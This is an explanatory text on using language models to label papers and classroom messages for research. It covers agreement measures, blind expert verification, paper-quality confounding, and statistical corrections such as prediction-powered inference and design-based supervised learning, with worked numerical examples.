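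Usually only two of the 72 labels apply, so any two raters will agree that most are absent. Liu and colleagues therefore used Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. If one rater chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another chooses only "Grading", the similarity is 1/2. The human raters averaged 0.52 with one another on about 285 shared messages, while models and humans averaged 0.30. By the usual standard, agreement with human raters, the models did much worse than people.

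A verifier with a doctorate in education and teaching experience, who had taken no part in the labelling, then compared 855 pairs of label sets. Each pair belonged to the same message, in random order and without any sign of who had produced which set. The verifier could prefer one set, accept both or reject both. In 555 pairs, one set came from a human and the other from a model. The verifier had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the human's labels 265 times and the model's 250 times, which is close to an even split (p = 0.54). The results for each model were:

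| Model | Jaccard similarity with humans | Comparisons won against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The verifier was responding to something in the labels rather than guessing. Guessing would also have produced an even split overall, but it would rarely make the models' results differ this much (p = 0.003 by a chi-squared test). The even split is an average of better and worse models. Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models would have won 55% of the comparisons.

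Agreement with humans still separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. The three models that agreed most with the human raters also won the most comparisons, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.83, although five models are too few to establish a pattern. But agreement made all the models look worse than people. One likely reason is that the practice rounds gave the human raters shared habits, which raised their agreement with one another without leading the verifier to judge their labels any better.

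The results for single labels show the same pattern. When only a model had chosen "ELA Skills Development" (English language arts), the verifier approved of it in 61% of cases, compared with 30% when only a human had. The humans had agreed on this label fairly well (0.48), so Liu and colleagues conclude that the humans shared an overly cautious reading of it. For "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to pupils at different levels), the verifier approved of 86% of the human choices and only 27% of the models'. But half of the labels had 18 or fewer such cases, which gives a margin of error of at least ±23 points for a percentage near 50%. With so many labels, some large gaps will also appear by chance.

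These results also rest on one verifier, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human raters. They could have measured how much the preferences depended on the verifier by having a second one judge even 100 of the same pairs.

Labelling classroom messages or interviews is like assigning the interpreted categories in a survey of papers, because the text may not state the answer. The main difference is that papers are longer. A verifier can reread a short message or interview passage for every comparison, but both label sets for a 20-page paper may omit something that only a full reading would reveal. For facts that a paper states, a verifier can look up the answer instead of choosing which label set they prefer.

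Blinding removes any prejudice for or against models, but not mistakes that the verifier shares with the raters. Shared mistakes are a serious risk for ratings of author skill.

### Paper quality in the capability labels

Jie and colleagues extracted capability descriptions in order to predict which conference submissions would be accepted. They trained BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, on one kind of text at a time. Its accuracy on papers held back for testing was:

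| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title | 58.8% |
| Author information | 59.3% |
| Core idea | 61.3% |
| Capability description | 64.2% |
| Abstract | 68.3% |

The published precision and recall figures imply that about 42% of the test papers were accepted, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 58% of the time. Author information (names, positions, countries and affiliations) barely improved on that accuracy, while the capability description raised it by more than six points.

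The description of the authors' skills may carry information about the quality of the paper itself, so this result doesn't establish that skill matters more than position or affiliation. DeepSeek-R1 inferred the skills from the finished papers, and the prompt also asked it to rate how well each paper was written and presented. Thorough experiments and clear writing impress reviewers and also lead a model to describe the authors as highly capable. The description's accuracy lies between that of the core idea, which was meant to leave out results, and that of the abstract, which usually includes them.

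An early prediction can't use the finished paper, so Jie and colleagues also tested a version that estimated capability from the author information and the idea. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.3%, which they describe as a minor drop. However, BERT had already reached 61.5% with the same limited information, so removing the finished paper eliminated most of the lead over BERT. Names and job titles reveal little about differences in skill, which may also explain some of the loss.

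A cleaner test would be to rate authors on one paper and use that rating to predict the outcome of a later one. If the rating predicted that outcome no better than author information did, the original advantage probably came from the quality of the paper being judged.

The model's training data may also have included acceptance decisions. In *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain that a test of prediction is valid only if the model's training data don't overlap with the test data. Most of the submissions and their reviews were public before DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, so the model may have learned the outcomes of some submissions. Testing it on papers submitted after the release would avoid this problem.

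Neither the experts' agreement with the models nor a blind verifier could rule out the influence of paper quality, because the experts, the models and the verifier would all be judging the same finished papers.

### How accurate labels can bias a result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether highly skilled groups get more papers accepted. The collection contains 500 accepted and 500 rejected papers, and half of the groups in each set are highly skilled, so skill has no connection with acceptance. A model labels most groups correctly, but it overrates some groups with strong papers and underrates some with weak ones:

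| | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that are highly skilled | 250 | 250 |
| Other groups wrongly labelled highly skilled | 50 | 0 |
| Highly skilled groups that the model misses | 0 | 50 |
| Groups labelled highly skilled | 300 | 200 |

The model labels 90% of the groups correctly, and its kappa with the true labels is 0.80. The overall number of highly skilled groups is also correct. But the model labels 60% of the groups with accepted papers as highly skilled, compared with 40% of those with rejected papers. The researcher would report a large difference that doesn't exist. A human rater influenced by paper quality in the same way as the model would agree with its labels and find the same difference.

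*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on replacing survey participants with models, gives the general rule for two groups of equal size. If the errors average +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in the other, they cancel out overall but change the difference between the groups by δ. In the example, the errors average +0.1 for accepted papers and −0.1 for rejected ones, so δ is 0.2.

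Errors unrelated to acceptance do less harm. If the model mislabelled a random 10% of groups, the analysis would still show no difference where none existed, and a real difference of 20 points would appear as 16.

A less accurate rater can produce a better estimate in a later analysis. *Benchmark Illusion* simulates 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on side effects is 1.0, measured as a logistic regression coefficient. A rater with 85% accuracy and random errors gives an estimate of 0.62. A rater with 93.6% accuracy gives 0.37 because it misses side effects mainly in treated patients, and one with 93.8% accuracy gives 1.43 because it misses them mainly in untreated patients.

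The same paper gives a real example from a trial of a literacy programme, using pupils' essays. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with the original human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight models. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B's scores (0.65) gave the estimate closest to the human result.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk did not correlate with how well human raters agreed on the task.

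Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, usually because a result had crossed the significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% for results close to that threshold. A second set of human labels would also change the significance of some of these results, so the 31% error rate doesn't come entirely from faults in the models. Newer models may do better, but researchers still need evidence about the errors in their own data.

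### Correcting an estimate with human labels

That evidence can come from a random sample of papers that people label by hand. Researchers use the sample to estimate the model's average error and subtract it from the result for the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected average = (average model label on all the other papers) − (average of model label minus human label in the sample)

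Suppose a model says that 42% of 10,000 papers use human evaluation. People label a random sample of 500 further papers and find human evaluation in 150 of them (30%), while the model finds it in 200 (40%). The model's average error is 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 42 − 10 = 32%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[V(f − Y)/n + V(f)/N]

where f is the model's label, Y is the human label, V is the variance, n is the size of the sample and N is the number of other papers. If the model and the people disagree on 60 of the 500 papers, the margin is ±3.1 points. With the human labels alone, it would be ±4.0 points, and reaching ±3.1 would take about 860 hand-labelled papers. The model's labels therefore save about 360 readings, even though they are wrong by 10 points on average.

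The saving disappears if the model makes too many errors on a given label. If 5% of papers have a feature, and false positives and false negatives each make up 3% of all papers, the model's accuracy is 94%. But the variance of its errors is 0.060, compared with 0.048 for the human labels, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose a weight, which reduces the model's influence when its labels are poor.

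Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces, corrects the label of each paper before the researcher runs a regression:

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label from the model's label and other information about the paper. R is 1 if a person labelled the paper and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the paper was chosen for human labelling. Suppose people label one paper in ten, and g is 1 for ten papers whose correct label is 0. The nine papers without a human label keep the value 1, and the one with a human label gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. The ten values add up to 0, which is the correct total. The corrected labels are suitable for averages and regressions but not for looking up a single paper, because a value of −9 is meaningless on its own.

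This version of the method treats the label as the outcome of the regression. It doesn't apply directly to the capability study, where the label is a predictor of acceptance. A researcher could instead make the label the outcome, as in the example above, and compare how common highly skilled groups are among accepted and rejected papers.

Model probabilities can make such corrections more precise. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that it matters whether researchers keep a model's probability for each label or only its top choice. If they keep only the top choice, a "yes" with a probability of 55% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%, though the first is much more likely to need correcting.

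### What the corrections assume about human labels

Researchers must choose the sample at random and know each paper's probability of selection. They can include a larger share of the papers that seem difficult, as long as they record the probabilities and leave no type of paper out. The survey of data labelling in NLP left out papers that were hard to label, so its hand-labelled sample couldn't be used to correct the model's errors on those papers. Researchers also need to finalize the prompt using other papers first, so that they don't fit it to the sample.

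The human labels must also be correct, or at least be the labels the researcher would want for every paper. In the example about skill, suppose accurate raters label 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers. On average, they will find that the model's labels are 10 points too high for accepted papers and 10 points too low for rejected ones. The correction will then change 60% and 40% to the true 50% for both groups. If the human raters make the same mistakes as the model, they will find no errors, and the false difference of 20 points will remain.

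In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) ran simulations with 50,000 items and a true effect of 1. Two simulated people labelled about a tenth of the items and tended to make mistakes on the same difficult ones. Using their combined labels to correct the estimates didn't fix them, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. In three scenarios, this method and two simpler ones gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low.

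Their solution adds a second correction. An expert decides the final labels for a random part of the human sample. These are used to correct the other human labels, which are then used to correct the model's. With both corrections, 94–96% of the 95% intervals in the simulations contained the true value. The typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, except in the hardest scenario, where the other human labels barely reduced it.

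The expert must also check some items on which the first two raters agreed, because otherwise nobody would discover the mistakes that both raters made. Surveys of papers that send only disagreements to a third person could also send a small random sample of the agreed cases with little extra work. But if the expert is wrong too, the estimate will still be biased, as Chew and Williams acknowledge.

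A correction also can't make up for a very small sample. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods brought false positives down to the intended rate but could increase the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false discoveries may do best to use a modest number of human labels and no model labels.

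### Bounds when there is no single correct label

Some papers may not have a correct label to recover. Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models tend to disagree on the same texts as people, propose calculating a range instead of a single estimate. For a yes-or-no label, they first count every ambiguous text as no and then count every ambiguous text as yes:

lower bound = (clear texts labelled yes) / (all texts)

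upper bound = (clear texts labelled yes + ambiguous texts) / (all texts)

If 300 of 1,000 papers clearly make a theoretical contribution and another 150 are ambiguous, the share of theoretical papers is between 30% and 45%. The width of this range is the share of ambiguous papers, and a larger collection doesn't narrow it.

Researchers can estimate the share of ambiguous papers without having people read every paper. They label the whole collection with several models and treat disagreement between the models as a sign of ambiguity. People then read a random sample and judge whether another label would be defensible for each paper, rather than which label is right. Researchers use these judgements to correct the models' figure. If the models disagree on 12% of all papers, and in the sample they disagree on 11% while people find 15% ambiguous, the corrected share is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%.

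This method still assumes that the labels of clear papers are correct, although Nakamura and colleagues also describe a version that relaxes the assumption. They recommend treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous paper can make the range too narrow, while calling a clear paper ambiguous only widens it.

Bounds can quickly become too wide for comparisons. Suppose the share of theoretical papers is 30–45% among accepted papers and 20–35% among rejected ones. The difference could be anywhere from −5 to +25 percentage points, so the researcher can't tell which group has the larger share. A clearer codebook is the best remedy, because it reduces the number of ambiguous papers.

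For author skill, even a narrow range could be wrong. If a polished paper leads every person and every model to overrate its authors' skill, none of them will mark it as ambiguous, and the bounds will be calculated as if the case were clear.
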